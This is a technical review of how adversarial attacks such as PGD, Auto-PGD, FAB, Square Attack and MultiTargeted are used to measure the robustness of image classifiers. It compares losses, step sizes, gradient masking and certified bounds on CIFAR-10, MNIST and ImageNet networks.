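In a paper that proposes a new attack, a low accuracy figure supports the claim that the attack is strong. A conservative author therefore runs the older attacks with sound code and as much computing time as the new one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers proposing attacks often fall short of this. Many compare methods that make different numbers of queries (passes through the network), which favours the method that makes more. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of attacks under a common query limit. They scored each one by how close it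 came to the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image.

### When an attack result is a valid upper bound

The argument for reporting the minimum holds only if every attack success is genuine. If one faulty attack counts false successes, it can produce the lowest accuracy, which then becomes the reported result. Averaging the results would reduce the effect of such an error.

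Every altered picture must lie within the stated radius, measured in the stated norm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack that breaks it with ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 would be informative, but it would not refute the claim. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, well above the 1.5 limit. Authors can catch pictures that exceed the radius by saving the altered pictures and measuring the distances again with separate code.

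The wrong labels must also come from the model the claim is about, including any processing before or after the network, but the attacker can use any model to find the altered pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) considers an attacker who may cover a small part of a picture with any pattern. Its experiment optimised patches against undefended networks and then tested the patched pictures on the defended ones, which labelled 80.9% and 85.7% correctly for two architectures. These figures are valid upper bounds because the defended systems mislabelled the rest. They may be very loose, since the patches did not target the defence and the certified accuracies are only 53.5% and 60.0%.

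Counting the undefended networks' correct labels would have measured a different system. In the same paper's test of an older version of the defence, one architecture classified 76.1% of the patched pictures correctly without the defence and 72.8% with it. Using the first figure for the defended system would have overstated its accuracy by 3.3 points.

The last condition is that the model always returns the same label for the same input. If its predictions are partly random, an attack can succeed by luck, and taking the minimum over many attempts counts these lucky successes. Randomized defences therefore need a different procedure.

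### Is the attack figure redundant beside a certificate?

Attacking a network that already has a certified accuracy is still useful, because certified accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining pictures are robust. For the certified pictures, the proof covers every attack within the radius, so an attack could only expose a bug in the verifier. Croce, Rauber and Hein argue that powerful attacks are needed on provably robust models too, because they show how tight the lower bounds are and so how well the verification method works.

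Attack figures also matter to authors who want to show that their certified model is better than someone else's. Proving that the model by Zhang and colleagues ranks first on MNIST required both its own certificate and attacks on the other eight models.

The objection is strongest when the undecided share is small. For example, no valid attack could lower the adversarial accuracy of the MTL-IBP network described earlier by more than 3.28 points.

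### Does the minimum favour large computing budgets?

Another objection is that the lowest figure depends on how much computing time an author has. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train.

Researchers evaluating their own model have an incentive to put too little effort into attacking it, because stronger attacks give a lower, less impressive accuracy. True robust accuracy does not depend on how much computation the attacks use, and every further drop under valid attacks brings the estimate closer to it. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who can compute 100 gradient steps can almost always compute 1,000.

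The objection is stronger when papers compare models. A well-funded group could attack a competitor's model for a week and its own for an hour, and part of the difference would then reflect effort. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest fixed budgets, with combinations of attacks for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each combination contains the smaller ones, so a group can start with the smallest and extend it later, and the estimate can only get tighter.

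They tested these combinations on 13 models they had not used to design them, over a range of radii. In the ℓ2 norm, the combination that needed the least computation did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the models, although AutoAttack makes up to 7,566 queries at a single radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, which most work on certified training uses, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

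More computing time does not always produce a much lower accuracy. Qin and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 model with 180 restarts of 200 steps each and reported 52.81% accuracy, while AutoAttack, which takes far less computation, gave 52.84%. Croce, Rauber and Hein timed several attacks against an undefended network on 500 CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 0.4, their own attack took 150 hours and reduced accuracy to 9.8%, whereas an older attack by Carlini and Wagner took 55 hours and reduced it to 9.2%.

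Authors can also save time without weakening the test. Once an attack succeeds on a picture, further attacks on it cannot change the count, so Goodfellow recommends using no more computation on it. If the faster attacks run first, the slower ones need to run only on the remaining pictures.

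## Why do two attacks on the same model differ by a few points?

Taking the lowest of several attack results matters only because different attacks give different results. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues published an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 89.69% clean accuracy and reported 62.5% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. A year later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks on it.

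| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 61.74% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss | 59.54% |
| FAB, targeted | 60.12% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% |
| All four, counting a picture as broken if any attack breaks it | 59.53% |

The network, test images and radius are the same in every row, so the seven-point spread comes entirely from how each attack searches. Even the three gradient-based attacks differ by 2.2 points. They use different losses, step sizes, numbers of runs and target classes, each of which can change the result by about a point.

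### Three losses

An attacker wants to change the predicted label, but that label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the input. Its gradient is therefore zero and can't guide the attack. The attacker instead maximises a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the count of errors.

The network gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, its logit, and returns the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a picture with correct label $y$, the usual losses are:

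$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\text{margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

$$\text{difference of logits ratio (DLR)} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The margin and DLR losses are positive exactly when some wrong class has a larger logit than the correct class. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which can fall a long way and still be higher than that of any other class.

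*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the logits for two altered versions of one picture, both within 8/255 of the original. The margin and DLR values below follow from those logits.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
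| DLR | −0.358 | 0.135 |
| Label | correct | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects version 1, which lowers the probability of the correct class but does not fool the network because the lost probability is spread over many rival classes. The other two losses rank the versions correctly.

One attack can reach a higher cross-entropy than another on a picture and still fail to break it, and this happens often enough to affect published figures. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an older attack by Carlini and Wagner broke 190 pictures that PGD with cross-entropy had failed to break, even though PGD had reached a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average. Liu and colleagues put the share of such pictures at 1.5% to 3%.

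Xie and colleagues measured the effect on stronger networks, the ten CIFAR-10 models then at the top of the public leaderboard RobustBench. They ran PGD with 100 steps and changed only the loss. The margin loss gave an accuracy 1.4 to 2.1 points lower than cross-entropy on seven of the ten models, and 5.4 points lower on another. But on three of eleven ImageNet models, cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy of the three losses.

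They propose a fourth loss, the strongest rival class's probability minus the correct class's. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two gradients, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the strongest rival's. It beat the other three losses on all 29 models they tested, by 0.03 to 1.56 points.

### How large logits erase the gradient

Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which comes from computer arithmetic. Its gradient with respect to the input is

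$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the weights in this sum are tiny. With only two classes, the correct one $y$ and a rival $r$, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = p_r\,(\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y)$$

With one rival class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by the rival's probability, $p_r$. If the correct class leads by 2, $p_r$ is about 0.12. Multiplying all logits by 10 changes no predicted labels, but it raises the lead to 20 and reduces $p_r$ to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Multiplying them by 100 raises the lead to 200 and reduces $p_r$ to about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in the usual single-precision format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer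 stores zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged.

The choice of attack mattered a great deal for a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 40.22% under the four attacks together. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, ordinary PGD became far more effective.

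The DLR loss is designed to avoid the shrinking gradient weights of cross-entropy. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant scales its numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all logits cancels in both, so neither changes the loss. The margin loss does change with the scale of the logits, but its gradient weights don't shrink as those of cross-entropy do, and it works well on Atzmon's network.

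Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that rounding errors are a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks fail. Before each step, their attack divides the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiplies them by a factor $t$, chosen to keep the relative rounding error small. It then applies ordinary cross-entropy. They tested it on Carmon's network with 100 steps of PGD:

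| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.60% |
| DLR | 60.67% |
| Margin | 60.47% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy, $t = 1$ | 59.73% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy, $t$ recomputed at each step | 59.70% |

The last figure is within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's 59.53% and required far less computation. This doesn't establish that rounding was the problem on this network, because rescaling also changes how the gradient's weight is divided among the wrong classes. In a ten-class example that Yu and colleagues plot, the correct class's logit is only 0.2 above its closest rival's. Under plain cross-entropy, that rival receives 62% of the total weight on wrong classes. With $t = 1$, the attack multiplies the logits by 5, and the rival's share rises to more than 99%.

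In Liu and colleagues' example, the correct class had a probability of 30%, far from where rounding matters, yet choosing by cross-entropy still gave the wrong picture. Some of the improvement on Carmon's network may therefore come from concentrating on one rival class. That can't be the full explanation either, because the margin loss uses only the closest rival and still leaves accuracy 0.77 points higher than the rescaled loss does.

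### Step size

Even with a good loss, PGD needs a step size. Long steps may jump back and forth over a peak of the loss, while short ones may never reach it. Croce and Hein compared three fixed sizes in 2020, using cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts:

| CIFAR-10 network | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
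| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |

The best step size differs from network to network. A step of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted region at once, is the worst choice for the first two networks and by far the best for the third. An author who copies a step size from another paper can easily weaken the attack by a point or more without noticing.

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, chooses the step size during the run. The user sets only the total number of steps. The first steps have size 2ε, so the attack begins by exploring the whole region. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm then decides whether to halve the step size, which it does if either of two conditions holds:

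- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point found so far. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and the intervals then shrink by three percentage points at a time to a minimum of 6%. A run of 100 steps has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At step 22, for example, the attack halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the steps so far raised the loss.

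Each update also includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If $u^{t+1}$ is the point an ordinary PGD step would reach from $x^t$, the next point is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\!\left(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

Auto-PGD with five restarts reduced accuracy on Carmon's network to 61.47%. The comparison also included six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum), and the strongest reduced it to 61.79%. With cross-entropy loss, average accuracy over 43 networks was 54.84% under the strongest fixed setting and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. The gain is usually less than a point, but Auto-PGD also removes the need to guess a step size.

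### More steps and more restarts

Additional attack steps raise the success rate a lot at first and then hardly at all. Liu and colleagues give success rates for their attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. These rates appear to include images the network misclassifies even without an attack, so subtracting each rate from 100% gives the adversarial accuracy.

| Total steps | Accuracy |
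|---|---|
| 10 | 43.13% |
| 20 | 41.66% |
| 50 | 41.35% |
| 500 | 41.21% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.47 points, but increasing it from 50 to 500 lowered accuracy by only 0.14. Croce and Hein warn that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few steps.

Some authors still shorten AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps instead of 100, leaves out FAB and tests a quarter of the images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Because it makes all three changes at once, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from using fewer steps.

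Restarts can also strengthen an attack. On Carmon's network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 61.74% with one run and 61.47% with the best of five. For an MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.3, the same change lowered accuracy from 90.57% to 89.40%. The drop was about four times as large on the second network, probably because its loss has more separate peaks where a run can get stuck.

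That MNIST network has a long record of attacks because its creators invited others to break it and kept a public leaderboard. Their own entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), a separate paper from the one on interval bounds, tuned PGD for this network by searching over losses, step sizes and optimisers (the rules that turn a gradient into a step). Its usual starting point is the margin loss with the Adam optimiser and a step size of 0.1, which drops tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

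| Attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, as first listed | 89.62% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, tuned | 89.03% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 1,800 restarts, tuned | 88.21% |

Tuning lowered the measured accuracy by 0.59 points without adding computation per attack. Lowering it by the remaining 0.82 points took 360 times as much computation, with up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image instead of 5,000. Combining all the paper's attacks brought the accuracy to 88.18%. In 2020, Square Attack reached 88.56% on the same network with at most 5,000 queries and no gradients, so a different kind of search achieved almost as much as a very large number of restarts.

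### Choosing a target class

The margin loss always pushes towards whichever rival is strongest at the moment, and that may be a rival that can never win. Gowal and colleagues show this with an input that is a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. Let class 0 be correct, let δ be the change to the input, and let ε = 1. The following values reproduce the situation they draw:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.5\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

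The model would predict class 1 only if δ were above 2, which is outside the permitted range. It predicts class 2 whenever δ is below −2/3, so adversarial examples exist, but only for negative δ.

The margin loss is the larger of the two expressions. Its graph is a V with the lowest point at δ = 0. If PGD starts to the right of 0, it climbs the right arm towards class 1 and stops at δ = 1, where the loss is −0.5 and the label is still correct. If it starts to the left, it reaches δ = −1, where the loss is 0.5 and the label is wrong. Small steps never cross the bottom of the V, because the gradient always points away from it. A random start falls on the wrong side half the time, so two restarts succeed with probability

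$$1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$$

Gowal and colleagues propose an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs once for each wrong class $t$, maximising $z_t - z_y$. Here one run maximises $z_1 - z_0$ and fails. The other maximises $z_2 - z_0$, a straight line that rises to the left, so it reaches δ = −1 from any starting point. The attack therefore always succeeds within two runs.

In a less favourable version of the example, PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time. About 13% of starting points then lead to an adversarial example, so PGD would need 21 restarts to succeed with 95% probability.

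In a test designed to be hard for PGD, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% if both wrong classes could win and 92.39% if only one could. Few wrong classes can win on a robust network, so this weakness of PGD matters most for the networks with the strongest robustness claims.

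#### The guarantee for locally linear networks

Gowal and colleagues also prove that MultiTargeted finds the highest possible margin loss, and therefore an adversarial example whenever one exists, under two conditions. The network's logits must be a linear function of the input, $Wx' + b$, throughout the permitted region, and the region must be convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a network with $C$ classes, this takes $C - 1$ runs, one for each wrong class.

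Each run maximises $z_t - z_y$, which is linear on a convex region, so the run cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. At any point the margin loss equals the largest of these differences, so its maximum over the region is the largest of the $C - 1$ maxima. Gowal and colleagues also state the result for cross-entropy, but this proof fails there because a point where several rival classes score fairly high can have a higher cross-entropy than any point that favours a single rival.

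If the network is not linear in the region, $z_t - z_y$ may have several peaks, and a single run per class can end on a lower one. Each class then needs many starting points. With ten classes, ordinary PGD can use nine times as many starts for its one loss as MultiTargeted can use for each class, for the same compute. The appendix also gives two-dimensional examples where the region is not convex and a slight shift of the input can change which attack is more likely to succeed.

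To see how linear real networks are, Gowal and colleagues computed gradients at a hundred random points around each of several test pictures. The more nearly linear the network, the fewer the directions in which those gradients point. CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than MNIST networks, and a small MNIST network was closer than two larger ones. The results of attacks with 1,000 steps and 180 runs per picture fit this pattern:

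| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, their own, similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, their own, small | 74.13% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was stronger than PGD on the three networks that behave more linearly and weaker on the other two. With 180 starts for each class instead of 20, it reached 88.45% and 92.05% on those two, about the same as PGD. The choice of loss can also affect a comparison between networks. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers appeared more robust than its plain counterpart under ordinary PGD, but about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

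Croce and Hein saw a similar difference with the DLR loss. On Carmon's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 60.64% after five untargeted runs of Auto-PGD and 59.54% after nine targeted runs. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the untargeted runs were stronger, leaving 89.75% accuracy compared with 90.57% for the targeted runs. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain some of the improvement on CIFAR-10 but can't explain the opposite result on MNIST.

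#### When there are too many classes to try

AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unchanged picture. That covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, but not on ImageNet, which has 1,000. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) includes two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed but a targeted attack succeeded on another class, ranked 18th by logit in one example and 52nd in the other.

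A high logit shows that a rival has little ground to make up, but not how fast it can do so. Melamed and colleagues divide the gap by the speed at which it closes. For the predicted class $\ell$ and a rival $j$, they compute

$$\frac{z_\ell - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_\ell \rVert}$$

If the network were linear, this would be the ℓ2 distance to the nearest input where the two logits are equal. A rival class whose logit is 2 lower, with the gap shrinking by 1 per unit of change, is at distance 2. One whose logit is 5 lower, with the gap shrinking by 10 per unit, is at distance 0.5, so it is a much better target despite its lower logit.

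Their attack computes this score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD against the nine best. It fooled the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models they tested on every picture that AutoAttack did, and on several more. It needs 1,900 forward and backward passes in total per picture, while AutoAttack needs 9,727.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist. Atzmon's network did so through the scale of its logits, and a better loss was enough to solve the problem. Other kinds of masking defeat every gradient-based loss. In Croce and Hein's results, the attack that revealed the weakness varied from one network to another:

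| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang, first model, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

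The output of Xiao's network jumps as the input changes, so a gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points. FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at the clean 79.28%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowered accuracy the most. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy on a sample of 500 images to 8.0%, less than half of AutoAttack's 18.50%.

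A better loss doesn't help an attack if the gradient is misleading. On an MNIST network by Ding and colleagues, the rescaled loss of Yu and colleagues reduced accuracy to 94.80% in 2025. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had already reduced it to 91.42% on its own in 2020.

Authors can use Square Attack to check for gradient masking. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that uses only the model's outputs, and if it doesn't, the gradients are probably unreliable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies this check to its own defence and finds that Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks, as expected. Carmon's network also passes the check. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and the IBP-trained network described earlier both fail.

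Passing the check does not prove that gradients are sound, particularly if the author runs only one gradient-based attack. On Wang and Zhang's network, accuracy was 59.09% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 64.22% under Square Attack. An author who ran only these two would have seen the gradient-based attack lower accuracy more, as expected, and published an accuracy about twice the 29.35% measured under the combined attacks.

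The step size that works best can be another warning sign. On Zhang and Wang's network, huge steps of 2ε lowered accuracy by about ten points more than small steps did. Croce and Hein suspect that PGD with such large steps amounts to a random search, which works better than following the gradients when they are of little use.

### What each part of AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein chose the four attacks because they fail on different networks. Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps.

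Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once, without a target class. It is rarely the strongest of the four attacks on ordinary networks, but it did best on networks whose output is partly random. Lowering the network's confidence in the correct class as far as possible makes an adversarial example more likely to still be misclassified when the output varies.

Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which runs once for each of nine target classes, gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack on most CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. It was also the most dependable, since its accuracy was always less than 12 points above that of the best attack on the same model. The largest such gap was 89 points for cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

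FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also runs against nine targets, but it searches for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the most harmful change within the radius. It succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. It was the strongest of the four attacks on both of Wang and Zhang's networks.

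Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries, more than half of AutoAttack's total computation. On Carmon's network it added almost nothing. The targeted DLR runs alone left 59.54% accuracy, and the other three attacks, including Square Attack, together broke one more image out of 10,000. Square Attack did best on MNIST, where leaving it out would have raised the reported accuracy of Mądry et al.'s network by about two points.

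### Newer attacks

Most of the figures above for Carmon's network and for MNIST date from 2019 and 2020. AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Newer attacks mostly reach similar accuracies faster, and some lower accuracy a little further.

Liu and colleagues designed the sequential difference maximization (SDM) attack to avoid the failure of cross-entropy described above. Its first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages lower the probability of the second-ranked class, then the third and so on, so that the probability these classes lose goes to the strongest incorrect class. The accuracies below, again calculated from their success rates, are for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at ε = 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training.

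| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.45% | 51.53% |
| Auto-PGD | 42.72% | 50.63% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 43.72% | 46.30% |
| SDM | 41.21% | 45.57% |
| AutoAttack | 41.30% | 44.90% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of Auto-PGD | 40.98% | 44.65% |

PGD, SDM and the Carlini and Wagner attack each ran for 500 steps, and Auto-PGD had ten runs of 50. A paper that used only PGD would have reported accuracy 6.6 points higher than AutoAttack did on the MART network and 2.2 points higher on the other. SDM beats AutoAttack on one network and loses to it on the other, with 15% to 20% of the computation. SDM is not always the best single attack either, since at ε = 16/255 Auto-PGD made the first network misclassify slightly more images.

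On the first network, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack differ by only 0.27 points, but the two attacks break some different pictures. PGD alone broke 1.84% of the pictures, and Carlini-Wagner alone broke another 1.57%. Together, the attacks would leave 41.88% of the pictures unbroken.

Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on the ten leading CIFAR-10 models to test how much further they could lower accuracy than AutoAttack does. On nine of the ten, accuracy under the combination was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, which their tables list as "Mixing", it was 0.99 points lower. That model's accuracy was 74.96% under PGD with cross-entropy, 68.06% under AutoAttack, and 67.07% under the 17 attacks together.

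## How close do attacks come to the truth on models trained for certification?

Running more attacks on a network shows which of them is strongest, but not how many images have adversarial examples that all of them missed. A certificate puts at least a rough upper limit on that number. If a verifier has proved 93% of the test images robust and an attack leaves 94% accuracy, the attack has missed adversarial examples on at most 1% of the images, whatever its loss function or step size.

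### Testing AutoAttack against a proof

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network trained on CROWN-IBP bounds, with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it and got 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. They also put bounds on the error of any other attack result for the network.

| Attack | Accuracy | Above the true figure by |
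|---|---|---|
| FAB, targeted | 96.84% | 2.88 to 3.52 points |
| Attack in the original paper | 96.38% | 2.42 to 3.06 points |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 1.36 to 2.00 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 94.88% | 0.92 to 1.56 points |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 to 0.65 points |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 93.96% | 0 to 0.64 points |

The errors look larger as a share of the images an attacker could break. The network labels 9,838 of the 10,000 unchanged test images correctly, and between 442 and 506 of these have an adversarial example within the radius. AutoAttack found 442, which is at least 87% of them. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy found 306, or between 60% and 69%. The lower limits on both shares come from the certificate, which shows that an attacker could break at most 506 images.

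The IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Their own attack left 93.88% accuracy and AutoAttack left 92.83%, which is 1.05 points, or 105 images, lower. (The published table prints 2.42 points in this row, but that is the difference for the CROWN-IBP network one row above.) Nearly all of the reduction came from Square Attack, which left 92.88% by itself. The original figure was therefore too high by at least 1.05 points. The error may be larger, since Croce and Hein give no certified accuracy for this network.

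Oddly, the strongest attack on both networks was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, and Croce and Hein do not explain why. Certified training can't be the whole reason, because Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks they tested, including the one Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10 it was the strongest on only one of 28 networks.

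The size of the permitted region is a more likely cause. At ε = 0.3 an attacker can move a mid-grey pixel across 60% of the scale from black to white, compared with about 6% at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. A gradient describes the network only near the current point, so it is a poorer guide to the rest of a large region. ReLU units make this worse, because a unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the gradient even if it would switch on elsewhere in the region. IBP training may add to the problem, since Mao and colleagues note that it systematically deactivates units. Square Attack changes a whole patch of pixels at once, so it can cross a flat stretch where a gradient step would make no progress. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments isolates it.

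### Branch and bound as prover and attacker

The certificate for the CROWN-IBP network leaves up to 64 images undecided. To settle images like these, a verifier has to split the problem into smaller parts, and the usual method is branch and bound. It looks for the smallest lead that the correct class can have over a rival class anywhere in the permitted region, in four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the lead. If the bound is positive, the rival cannot win.
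2. If it isn't, run the network on an input that the bound suggests is bad. If the label is wrong, this input is an adversarial example and the search is over.
3. If the label is right, pick a ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative within the region, called an unstable unit. Split the region into a case where the unit's input is negative and a case where it is positive.
4. Repeat from step 1 for each case, and drop a case as soon as its bound is positive.

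In one case the unit outputs zero, and in the other it passes its input through unchanged. Either way it is linear, so the bounds get tighter. When no cases are left for any rival, the image is proven robust.

The first section of this report used a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, where $y$ is the correct class's lead:

$$y = 3 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

IBP could only show that $y \ge -1$. Branch and bound splits on the first unit and then, where necessary, on the second:

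- If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the first unit outputs zero. Then $y = 3 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at least 1.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, the second unit outputs zero. Then $y = 3 - (x_1 + x_2)$, which is again at least 1.
- If both are positive, then $y = 3 - (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 3 - 2x_1$, which is also at least 1.

Lowering the constant from 3 to 1.5 makes the network vulnerable, and the same search now works as an attack. In the first case, the lower bound is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, and the input that gives this value is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$. The network also outputs $-0.5$ at this input, so the adversarial example is real. Unlike PGD, which can get stuck at its starting point on this network, branch and bound doesn't use a starting point.

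On a real network the bounds are looser, and the suspicious input from step 2 often turns out to be harmless, so the verifier keeps splitting. De Palma describes how current programs limit the computation this takes. They pass pairs of linear bounds through the network, which is fast, and use extra multipliers to account for the splits already made.

With unlimited time, the search always ends in a proof or an adversarial example, so the undecided share falls to zero. Each split fixes one unit, and a network has a finite number of units, so splitting eventually fixes all the unstable ones. The network is then linear within each case, and linear programming finds the exact minimum of the lead and an input that attains it. But the number of cases can double with every unstable unit, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion cases.

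Croce and colleagues built an attack that uses the same idea but doesn't provide a proof. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces on which it is linear, and the attack finds the nearest adversarial example within one piece at a time. Solving every piece would give the exact answer, but there are far too many, so the attack samples at most 500 for each starting point.

### What a time limit leaves open

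Tjeng and colleagues were the first to get exact answers for whole MNIST test sets, in 2017. They translated the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable unit with input $s$ between $l$ and $u$, output $z$, and a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are

$$z \ge s, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le s - l(1 - a)$$

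If $a = 0$, the second and third constraints force $z = 0$. If $a = 1$, the first and fourth force $z = s$. These are the two cases of the ReLU. A standard solver first gets a quick bound by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. It then branches on $a = 0$ and $a = 1$.

Stable units need no such variable, so the verifier first identifies the stable units. It tries interval arithmetic and uses slower linear programs only where that fails. For a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU units, trained for certification at ε = 0.1, about 121 units per image could still be unstable after this step. The solver handled more than 95% of the test images without branching and took 3.5 seconds per image on average.

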